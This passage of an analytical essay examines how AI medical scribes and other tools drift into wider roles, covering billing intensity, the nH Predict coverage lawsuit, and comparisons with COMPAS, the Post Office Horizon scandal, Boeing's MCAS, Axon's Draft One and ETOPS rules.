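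Very little of that expertise would help with suggested diagnoses. Knowing that the scribe mixes up two drug names doesn't help a GP judge whether "osteoarthritis" is the right explanation for a swollen ankle. The GP would have to learn the new feature's weaknesses by seeing it make mistakes, and feedback on a diagnosis is slow. If the software wrongly reassures a patient like Mrs Ellis, the GP may find out when she is admitted to hospital, or may never find out.

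## How do paperwork tools in health care gain clinical and financial functions?

A GP can turn down a diagnostic feature offered by a supplier. Other changes to what a tool does are harder to refuse because they come through a software update, a manager's target or a more detailed note. Researchers have measured the effect on billing better than any other, and it seems that an AI scribe can change what a visit costs without gaining any new features.

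### From a note to an order

As well as transcribing Mrs Ellis's visit, the scribe already writes a summary, picks a code for osteoarthritis and drafts a letter to the physiotherapist. A later version might prepare an order for a knee X-ray, or warn the GP that breathlessness in a patient who has stopped a blood pressure tablet could mean heart failure. An agent could also book the X-ray, order a blood test and send the claim to an insurer.

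Each addition looks small because it reuses what the software has already produced, but it adds to what the GP approves by signing. A mistake in a note does harm only if someone later acts on it, whereas a mistake in an order sends Mrs Ellis for the wrong test as soon as the GP signs. An agent might book the test before the GP has looked at anything. Some of these additions also change how regulators classify the product.

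The warning about heart failure could help Mrs Ellis more than anything else on the list, depending on how the supplier builds it. The software could pick up her remark about the stairs if it works from the transcript, but not if it works from the finished note, which leaves the remark out.

Warnings like this can also bring in money. INFORMS's *Five Ways Healthcare Organizations Should Be Working with AI for Better Results* (2025), an article that promotes the software company Keebler Health, describes a system that flagged three patients with untreated heart failure, two of whom now have care plans. The article also suggests starting with "basic recapture opportunities". Recapture means recording a patient's long-term conditions again each year, which in the United States can raise what the government pays a private insurance plan for that patient. A clinic could therefore buy the same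 software to find sick patients or to increase revenue. If revenue is the main aim, the software may prioritize the diagnoses that pay best.

### Why a fuller note pays more

American insurers pay for most clinic visits according to the visit's level, and level 5 is the highest. The clinician chooses the level, and the note has to justify it. Digital Health Insights explains that a visit documented at level 3 can become level 5 if the note records more detail, even if the patient got the same care.

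Advisory Board (2026) describes several ways a scribe can increase income. The scribe's notes may show complexity or time that the doctor wouldn't have written down, and it may suggest codes the doctor would have left out. In both cases, insurers pay more for the same care. Doctors who save time may also see more patients, and insurers then pay more because patients get more care.

Nabla, a scribe company, reports an eight-week pilot at University of Toledo Health in which clinicians used its scribe without any coding assistant. Among visits by established patients, the share billed at level 4 rose from 41% to 45%, and the share billed at level 5 rose from 3% to 5%.

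Suppose level 3 pays $90, level 4 pays $130 and level 5 pays $180, and all the extra higher-level visits would otherwise have been level 3. Out of every 1,000 visits, 40 more at level 4 bring in an extra $1,600, and 20 more at level 5 bring in an extra $1,800. That averages $3.40 per visit, or $3.4 million a year for a health system with a million such visits annually.

Nabla has an interest in showing that its scribe pays for itself, and over only eight weeks, a change in the mix of patients could have affected billing. Still, the company itself reports higher billing as a benefit of its scribe, and says the increase happened without a coding tool.

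A much larger study by UCSF covered 1,565 physicians and nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. The 698 physicians who adopted a scribe gained 5.8% more than non-adopters in relative value units, which Medicare uses to set physician payments. According to TechTarget, this came to 1.81 units a week, or $3,044 a year for each physician. Adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week, so some of the money paid for additional care, and the total doesn't show how much average billing per visit rose.

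UCSF also found that insurers didn't reject more of the adopters' claims. This is only slight evidence against fraud, because insurers judge a claim largely by the note, and a scribe is very good at producing notes that look complete.

### Rising levels before the scribes came

The most striking billing increases are also the hardest to attribute to AI. HLTH (2026) reports an analysis by Trilliant Health, a health care data company, of billing at six large health systems that had publicly adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new patients' visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in these systems, reaching 80% at one of them. For established patients, the share rose by 7 to 12 points.

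But 2018 was years before the current scribes existed, and the billing rules changed in the meantime. A University of Pennsylvania study of 303,547 physicians and other clinicians at 389 organisations found that level 4 and 5 visits were already increasing between September 2020 and April 2021, when new guidelines on choosing the level came in (Medical Xpress, 2022). Some of the rise Trilliant reported must therefore have causes other than scribes. To isolate the effect of scribes, researchers would need to compare these systems with similar ones that had no scribes in the same years.

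Insurers have also looked at hospital stays. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of American insurers, analysed tens of thousands of maternity cases and found that hospitals were recording anaemia from acute blood loss significantly more often. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* describes two analyses from March 2026 in which patients looked sicker on paper but didn't get correspondingly more treatment. Neither analysis claims that AI was the cause.

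That pattern is more suspicious than a rise in visit levels alone, since sicker patients usually need more treatment. But a doctor can honestly record mild anaemia that needs no treatment. Hospitals were also billing for sicker patients before AI scribes arrived. HCC Buddy cites a government finding that Medicare stays at the highest severity level rose by almost 20% between the 2014 and 2019 financial years.

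### Honest capture or inflated claims?

Advisory Board quotes Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, as saying that investors, insurers and providers agree in private that scribes are increasing "coding intensity". The industry uses this term for how complex and costly the codes make patients look. If she is right, the disagreement is about whether the higher codes are accurate.

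The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls claims that AI is responsible for the rise in coding intensity "unsubstantiated" and points to an ageing population and hospitals' legal duty to code properly. A legal duty is weak evidence that every hospital complies with it, but the point about age is fair. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, also accepts that the rise may reflect better documentation rather than deliberate overbilling, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*

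The best evidence for this view comes from the randomised trial in Wisconsin. Consultant360 reports that professional coders reviewed the diagnosis codes and found that they improved significantly with the scribe. But the trial was small, and a clinic could record diagnosis codes more accurately while still exaggerating the level of a visit.

Insurers' actuaries tend to take the other view. When the consulting firm PwC asked them what was driving costs, nearly 70% put AI documentation and coding tools among their top three causes, and about one in five put them first, according to Digital Health Insights. The actuaries described notes that record more severe illness without any matching increase in the work done. These are the opinions of people whose industry pays the bills, and they don't measure how much of the increase in costs is unjustified.

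Both explanations are probably true of some notes. A doctor may have always spent ten minutes on a patient's depression without writing it down, and now gets paid for that work because it is recorded. But in Taylor and colleagues' pilot in California, a draft wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes, and an error like that, if uncorrected, can make a visit look more complex than it was.

A hospital could tell the two apart by asking coders to assign a level from the recording of a visit, without seeing the note or the bill. If the recording supports level 4, the old level 3 was too low, but if it supports only level 3, the new note has inflated the claim. The hospital can't run this test once it has deleted its recordings. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concludes that the accuracy of these tools may be difficult to verify and that their overall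 effect on spending is uncertain.

Even honest codes can raise the cost of health care. If insurers set their prices when doctors routinely recorded less work than they did, complete records raise spending for the same work. An insurer could respond by lowering the price of each billing level, which would hurt doctors who don't have a scribe.

Cigna, a large American insurer, has responded more bluntly. Since October 2025, it has automatically cut many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, according to HCC Buddy, which cites a policy brief in *npj Digital Medicine*. This may catch some inflated claims, but it also rewards detailed notes, which scribes produce easily. A doctor who did the work but typed only three lines about it is more likely to lose money, so the policy could persuade more clinics to buy scribes.

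### A forecast of recovery time

Insurers also use administrative software, and patients have alleged that insurers used one such tool to decide when their care should end. The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover older Americans in place of the government's own Medicare plan. After a serious illness or injury, a patient may need weeks in a nursing or rehabilitation facility, and the insurer decides how long it will pay.

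nH Predict, a tool from the company naviHealth, compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long the stay will last, how much the patient will recover and what help they will need at home. UnitedHealth Group's plans began using naviHealth's services in July 2019, and the group bought the company in 2020. A forecast like this is useful for planning. A family that expects a discharge in two weeks has time to install a handrail.

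In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth of using the tool "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs also allege that employees had to follow the tool's forecasts or risk losing their jobs.

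Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, adds that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, according to internal company documents. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to the average across many patients, it would leave staff little room to decide that people generally needed longer than the software predicted.

The complaint's most famous claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this is the share of denials overturned when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients did. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for everyone else may be much lower. The figure also measures how often denials were wrong,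 which is different from how often the tool's forecasts were wrong.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool". The company says about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage, but only its roughly 122 medical directors, all physicians, can deny it. It says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

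The company acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. Coverage can end at a review, so a patient with a short forecast may face that risk sooner, even if the physician who then looks at the case never sees the forecast. Similarly, software that orders a queue of X-rays affects when radiologists read each image, even if they read every one themselves.

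*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for advance approval of this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating parts of the approval process at the time. The staff called the figures troubling whether software or people were responsible, and didn't claim to have shown that nH Predict caused the rise.

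Later figures make the tool's role less clear. In a July 2026 letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite new findings by the health department's inspector general that UnitedHealthcare refused 12.6% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. The company says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for advance approvals in May 2023. If that is true, the refusal rate was about as high without the tool, which suggests that the insurer's policies mattered more than the forecast. These figures don't cover decisions to end a stay already under way, such as Lokken's.

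UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the refusals that patients or their doctors appealed, which supports the patients' broader complaint that the insurer refuses care it should cover.

No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the other two, which concern the insurance contract, continue. For that ruling, he had to assume the patients' allegations were true.

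The remaining dispute is fairly narrow. UnitedHealthcare's documents told customers that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, and the court must decide whether the company kept that promise. Either side could win whether or not the forecasts were accurate.

ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, describes an order of 9 March 2026 that requires UnitedHealthcare to hand over internal documents about nH Predict and the company's AI review board. The company must also produce pay and performance records for the staff involved. Those records may be more revealing than the algorithm, because they could show whether anyone was penalized for departing from its forecasts.

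*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, the patients oppose the company's late attempt to add a defence against their claim that they overpaid for their insurance.

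Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar case in Kentucky. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a judge let claims of fraud and breach of contract proceed. An *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the patients until 15 October 2026 to seek class status and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond.

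### Planned expansion and drift

In a planned expansion, unlike in drift (or scope creep), an organisation says at the outset that it is starting small in order to do more later. UCSF, for example, intends to move from scribes to chart summaries and then to diagnosis. The INFORMS article similarly advises suppliers to let customers "turn on" advanced functions once they have established "trust and utility".

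The cases described so far show how much the person in charge can vary.

| Change | Who approved it |
|---|---|
| Some British GPs use their scribe to suggest diagnoses | Each GP |
| The supplier changes the scribe at the Wisconsin hospital | The supplier, which needn't give notice |
| UnitedHealthcare tries a new model for advance approvals | An internal committee |
| Visit levels rise in Toledo without a coding assistant | Nobody, though clinicians chose each code |

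The decision by UnitedHealthcare's committee shows that a deliberate decision isn't always a careful one. According to *Refusal of Recovery*, minutes from early 2021 record that tests of the model had produced faster reviews and more denials. The minutes attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed, and the committee tentatively approved the model the following month. That explanation was convenient and may have been correct, but only an independent review of those denials could have confirmed it.

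Planning a tool's new functions still has advantages. Somebody has to make a decision on a known date, and patients or regulators can ask that person for the evidence. When a tool drifts into new functions, there may be no such decision to examine. Planning also lets the organisation choose its tests before it knows the results.

A staged plan can make the next stage seem inevitable. A hospital that bought its scribe as a first step towards AI diagnosis has a reason to interpret six months without incident as success. "Trust and utility" is also a poor standard for moving on, since doctors can trust a scribe and find it useful without learning anything about how well it diagnoses. The starting tasks need checking too, because the INFORMS article's examples of low-risk work include suggesting codes, which affects what insurers pay, and reading normal X-rays, which is low-risk only if someone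 has already established that the X-rays are normal.

nH Predict could be an example of either, depending on whose account is right. If the company's is, a planning tool has remained a planning tool. If the patients' is, managers turned a forecast into a limit by setting a target, without necessarily changing a line of software. A hospital that reviews only new features would miss a change like that, just as it would miss the rise in billing in Toledo.

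### The argument for connecting everything

Some supporters of AI think that limiting it to notes is a bigger mistake than expanding its role. Wachter's view that the scribe is only "a single", in baseball terms, implies that most of the benefit lies in helping doctors decide. The modest time savings that Rotenstein and colleagues found also support going beyond notes. The savings are modest partly because doctors still have to enter orders, write to the specialist and update the list of medicines after finishing the note.

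At Mrs Ellis's visit, an isolated scribe would record that she is breathless and has stopped taking a tablet, and do nothing more. A connected scribe could compare this with her history, draft an order for a blood test that helps detect heart failure, and show it to the GP before she leaves. If the GP agrees, Mrs Ellis might start treatment months earlier. Limiting the scribe to taking notes would protect her from a wrong order but not from a missed diagnosis.

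A connected tool also passes its mistakes along. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one scribe turned an inaudible answer into an aspirin allergy. A doctor might question that in an isolated note, but in a connected system the same error could update the allergy list, block a prescription and appear in the referral letter. A later reader would then find three records that agree because they all came from one bad recording.

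One advantage of drafting orders over drafting notes is that the GP can see an unnecessary X-ray on the screen and cancel it, whereas a missing sentence in a note is easy to overlook. But a missing order is just as easy to overlook, and a GP who has come to expect the software to suggest the right tests may be less likely to think of one it left out.

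## What happened when other industries widened a tool's job?

AI scribes are too new for anyone to know where expanding their functions will lead. Other industries widened their tools' jobs years ago, and courts, inquiries and regulators have since examined the results. Five cases left enough evidence to compare: a questionnaire for managing offenders, the accounts of Britain's post offices, a piece of flight software, an AI tool that drafts police reports, and the rules on how far twin-engine aircraft may fly from an airport.

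### A supervision tool in the sentencing court

American probation and parole departments first used risk assessment tools to choose supervision and treatment for offenders. The company Northpointe designed one of these tools, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), to help corrections departments place and manage offenders and plan their treatment. It uses an interview and the offender's criminal file. One part assesses needs, such as housing or help with drug use. The other scores the risks of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten.

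Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS in 2012 as the statewide tool for its own officers. The scores also reached judges because they came attached to presentence reports, which judges read for background before sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley describes how one judge used them.

Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three COMPAS risk scales. His presentence report included a warning that risk scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to consider the scores in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision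 and the risk assessment. The sentences came to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Wisconsin doesn't seem to have adopted COMPAS for sentencing through a single decision. The corrections department chose it for another purpose, and prosecutors and judges found its assessments in the file. A state appeals court accepted its use in sentencing in 2015, and the state's Supreme Court did the same in State v. Loomis in 2016. Kentucky law, by contrast, requires judges to consider such assessments.

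Nobody had completed a study of how well COMPAS predicted reoffending in Wisconsin, and results from other states were mixed. A New York study found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prisons found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, and a 2010 study found the general scale acceptable but not the violence scale. The news organisation ProPublica analysed 10,000 defendants in Florida and found that COMPAS was far more likely to overrate the risk of Black defendants than of white ones. Northpointe disputes that analysis.

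Even an accurate COMPAS score describes a group of people rather than an individual. Wisconsin's corrections department says that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has done badly under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even with no violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases. Sentencing also has purposes that COMPAS doesn't address, since the chance of a future crime doesn't indicate how much punishment a past one deserves.

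The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the tool's use. Judges may consider the scores but may not use them to determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Presentence reports must warn judges of the tool's limits, including that Northpointe didn't develop it for sentencing. The restrictions are hard to apply because a judge may still use the score to help assess whether an offender can live safely in the community. In a borderline probation case, that is nearly the same question as whether to send the offender to prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. A written decision can show that a judge had other reasons, but not which reason was decisive.

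It isn't clear that COMPAS harmed Loomis. The judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without it, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may be right, but that statement is no stronger evidence than the Home Office caseworkers' belief that AI summaries hadn't influenced them.

Loomis could check the answers about his criminal record that went into the scores, but not how Northpointe weighted them, because the company treats that as a trade secret. The judges didn't know either, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". The court had also refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief about the tool. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the company's announcement, published under the name equivant, has a headline about the court affirming the use of COMPAS in sentencing.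 The announcement quotes the court's condition that judges observe the limitations, but the headline, which is the part most buyers will remember, doesn't list them.

### Branch accounts as proof of a crime

The UK Post Office uses Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, for its branches' accounts. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, found that the Post Office used Horizon's data as proof that money had actually gone missing when it prosecuted postmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales between 2000 and the autumn of 2013.

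Accounts need to meet a much higher standard in a criminal court than in a back office. If Horizon shows a branch £2,000 short, the back office has reason to recount the cash and look for a mistyped entry. When the same figure is used to help convict somebody, the prosecution needs to rule out a software error as the cause of the shortfall.

The Post Office authorised the new use by bringing the cases. As a private prosecutor, it didn't have to persuade a separate prosecuting authority that the data was good enough. The courts were the only outside check, and each saw one branch and one shortfall, which would have made a pattern of software errors hard to notice.

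The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the older version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate. A postmaster who blamed the software therefore had to argue against an organisation that knew far more about it and denied the problem.

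According to The Postal Museum's *Post Office Horizon Scandal*, the Post Office wrongfully prosecuted nearly 1,000 people, and the inquiry linked at least 13 suicides to the scandal. The Independent reports that about 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation in July 2025. Most of them can't have been prosecuted, so Horizon must have harmed them when used for its original purpose, accounting, presumably because they had to make up shortfalls that didn't exist. Horizon was therefore unsafe even before its use was widened to prosecutions, which made the consequences much worse for some people.

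Correction took many years. The prosecutions based on Horizon data ended in 2013, and the Post Office's *Horizon & Inquiry* page says it has brought no private prosecutions of any kind since 2015. Hundreds of convictions have since been quashed, but most sub-postmasters were still waiting for full compensation in 2025. Williams began the inquiry assuming that the current version of Horizon was much more robust than the old one. After hearing evidence from Fujitsu and from postmasters who use the current version, he now thinks this assumption may not be wholly justified, which shows that a newer version needs its own evidence too.

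### Flight software at low speed

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handles. To compensate, Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that can push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from American agencies and nine foreign regulators, explains that MCAS was originally for tight turns at high speed. Without it, the aircraft might not have met the handling rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

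Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a small change. According to Insurance Journal (2020), only two lines in 482 slides at a May 2012 technical meeting mentioned it, and they described a minor modification that worked only at higher speeds. Boeing also indicated that MCAS would rarely activate, so the FAA didn't review it in detail.

During test flights in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS, the 737 Max's flight-control software, to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. Boeing also gave the software more power to push the nose down. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports an inspector general's finding that Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing the increase in power. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft didn't.

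Boeing didn't properly redo the hazard assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed, and some certification documents never described the extension to low speeds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* goes further, reporting that Boeing didn't re-run its safety assessments on the updated software.

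The assessment depended heavily on how quickly pilots would react if MCAS activated by mistake. Certain failures count as "catastrophic" if pilots need at least ten seconds to counter them, and the manufacturer then has to build in specific safeguards. Boeing decided that pilots would respond within four seconds, which helped put the failure in the less severe "major" category. MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and 2.7 degrees in ten. An employee who flew in one of the early simulator trials said more analysis was needed, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA about those trials.

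The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's own guidance on reaction times. It cites a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to react than the guidance assumed, even when they expected something to go wrong. A test pilot waiting for a particular fault is a poor guide to how a crew will react on an ordinary flight. Similarly, a doctor checking a scribe's notes during a trial is a poor guide to how doctors will check them in everyday practice.

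Boeing largely approved its own change, because the FAA lets manufacturers' staff do some certification work on its behalf. The FAA first kept approval of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to a group of about 1,500 such staff at Boeing. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process and still ended up with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

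MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times, and the crash killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The final operating manual omitted information about MCAS that an earlier draft had included, so the pilots were less likely to know what was happening.

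An omission in a written record also contributed to the Lion Air crash. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the same aircraft had the same problem the day before. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. After landing, the captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the cut-out switches. No software wrote the log, and everything in it may have been accurate, but the next crew lacked information that could have saved them.

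The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. Its summary of the aircraft's return to service (FAA, 2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The House committee's Democratic staff stress that the crashes had no single cause, and also blame Boeing's secrecy and the FAA's weak oversight. Still, extending MCAS to low speeds probably mattered a great deal, since the original version might well not have activated so soon after take-off.

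### Police reports from body cameras

Draft One is the closest of the five to an AI scribe. It turns the audio from a police officer's body camera into a draft of the written report, which the officer has to review and approve before submitting. Police Magazine reports that Draft One's maker, Axon, which also makes Tasers, says American officers can spend up to 15 hours a week on what is essentially data entry. Police in Oklahoma City were already using the software in August 2024 (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024, *Cops are using AI to write reports*).

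An Axon product manager told ASIS International that audio is especially suited to "low-severity" incidents. In these, the crime is usually over by the time the officer arrives, and most of the work is talking to victims and witnesses. A struggle with a suspect would be harder to capture, because much of what matters may make no recognisable sound. The same limitation keeps Mrs Ellis's swollen ankle out of her scribe's note, but in a police report the missing detail could be who hit whom first.

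Some police forces limited Draft One to minor incidents at first. There is little public evidence of how many have since allowed it for serious crimes. Axon has expanded the product, and its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) covers drafting from Axon's evidence system and two of its other record systems. This makes the tool easier to use for more reports, but it doesn't show that officers use it for more serious crimes.

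Axon is also building a feature that learns each police agency's preferred style and formatting. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* presents it as a way to reduce the edits officers have to make. This is a sensible way to save time, but fewer routine edits will make it even harder to tell whether an officer has read the draft.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 using records from dozens of police agencies. EFF quotes an Axon manager as saying the company doesn't store the original draft "by design", because it doesn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. If a report falsely claims that a suspect threatened an officer, nobody can later tell whether the claim came from the software or the officer. If the officer generated the report twice, nobody can tell whether the two versions differed.

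EFF isn't neutral, because it wants police to stop using AI for reports, but the manager's statement supports its main complaint. A defendant may still be able to compare the report with the camera recording. That is better protection than a patient has once a scribe's recording is gone, as long as somebody has the time to watch hours of video.

Utah and California passed laws on AI-assisted police reports in 2025, and EFF calls the laws an important first step. Utah requires a disclaimer on reports that AI helped to write, and officers must certify that they checked them for accuracy. California also requires disclosure, and makes police departments keep the first draft. California's rule is more useful because comparing the first draft with the final report shows what the officer changed, though finding what the officer missed would still require the recording. Neither law addresses which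 crimes police use AI for.

It is unclear whether Draft One has harmed anyone. EFF says the missing records make it "extremely difficult if not impossible" to assess the effect on justice over time. The absence of a known scandal is therefore weak evidence that the tool is safe.

### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

American airlines once had to keep twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at the aircraft's speed on one engine. Flights beyond that limit are called ETOPS flights. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the regulator relaxed the limit. The first exceptions, in 1977, allowed 75 minutes over the Caribbean. Airlines then wanted to fly twin-engine aircraft to Europe, and the FAA extended the limit further.

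The main test was how often engines shut down in flight. The limit for each step is below, with a rough calculation of the risk that both engines fail.

| Furthest from an airport | First allowed | Most engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines on a six-hour flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 1 in 17 million |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 1 in 69 million |
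| 207 minutes (North Pacific only) | 2000 | 0.02 | 1 in 60 million |
| 240 minutes (certain areas) | 2007 | 0.01 | 1 in 208 million |

The last column uses a simplified model, not the FAA's own. If each engine shuts down at a rate of r per hour, the chance that one of the two stops during a flight of T hours is about 2rT. The other engine must then run for up to d hours to reach an airport, and the chance that it stops too is about rd. The chance of both engines stopping is therefore about 2r²Td. For the first row, r is 0.00005, T is 6 and d is 2, which gives 0.00000006, or about 1 in 17 million.

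Because this formula squares the shutdown rate but not the distance, doubling the distance doubles the risk, while halving the rate cuts it by three-quarters. The FAA could let aircraft fly further from land and still reduce the risk because it also required engines that shut down less often. The exception was the step to 207 minutes, which came with no stricter limit on shutdowns. The FAA allowed it only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute route.

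The formula assumes that the engines fail independently, which isn't always true. The FAA cites two twin-engine airliners that landed without power, one in 1983 after taking on too little fuel and one in 2001 after a fuel leak. The FAA's view was that everyone had been "extremely lucky", and no engine-shutdown rate would have predicted either case. The rules for extended flights therefore cover much more than engines. The systems that put out fires in the cargo hold have to last for the longest possible diversion, and the 2007 rule added a low-fuel warning.

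Both manufacturers and airlines had to qualify before aircraft could fly farther from an airport. Under the current approval standards in the FAA's *Appendix K*, an aircraft with a given type of engine normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA will judge it on its record. The 1988 guidance also required a year of flights at 120 minutes from an airport before an aircraft could move up to 180 minutes. An airline needed a year's experience with the aircraft to fly at 120 minutes, and another year at that distance to fly at 180.

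Scrutiny continued after approval. The FAA (2007) requires the world fleet to stay within the limits, such as 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for most flights beyond 180 minutes. If the rate rises too high, the regulator asks the manufacturers how they are addressing the problem and can order repairs or withdraw the approval.

The FAA investigates the cause of engine shutdowns before it takes away an airline's approval, because a single shutdown can put a small airline over the limit. An airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns without exceeding 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten such aircraft exceeds that rate after one. A GP practice that judged its scribe on one serious error, or on none, would also have too little data to judge it reliably.

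Airlines flew fewer than 1,000 of these extended flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half the rate the FAA had once thought possible. The FAA credits better designs and maintenance, which manufacturers introduced to keep their fleets under the limit. The FAA was judging its own programme, and engines would probably have improved anyway, but the limits gave manufacturers a strong reason to fix each fault.

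The FAA also approved the Boeing 777 for extended flights without the usual service record. Boeing had to show that the new aircraft didn't repeat the design flaws of earlier ones, and to test it rigorously on the ground and in the air. A manufacturer could therefore qualify an aircraft with or without a long record on easier flights, but either way it had to produce evidence about the harder ones.

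### What separates the good outcome from the bad ones

| Case | Evidence for the wider use | Who could have refused | What the people affected could check | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Mixed, with no study in Wisconsin | Each judge | Their answers, but not the weights | Unclear |
| Horizon | Staff knew, or should have known, of errors | Each court | Little, against the Post Office's denials | Nearly 1,000 wrongful prosecutions |
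| MCAS | Safety assessments not properly redone | The FAA, whose key engineers didn't know | Pilots had no description in the manual | 346 deaths |
| Draft One | Little in public | Each police force | The recording, but not the first draft | Unknown |
| ETOPS | Shutdown rates and years of service | The FAA | Nothing, for passengers | None attributed to the longer limits by the FAA |

Widening a tool's job doesn't always cause harm. Within about a decade, ETOPS tripled the distance twin-engine planes could fly from an airport, while their engines became more reliable. A tool can also cause harm without its job being widened. Thousands of Horizon claimants were harmed though they were never prosecuted. But all five cases involve some widening, so we can't tell from them whether tools that keep to their original job do less damage on average.

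A lack of fresh evidence fits the pattern better, although in the two worst cases somebody already had reason to worry. Post Office staff knew about errors, and Boeing had the results of its simulator trials, but the evidence didn't reach anyone who was both willing and able to say no. Under ETOPS, airlines and manufacturers had to bring their figures to the FAA before they could fly farther from a diversion airport.

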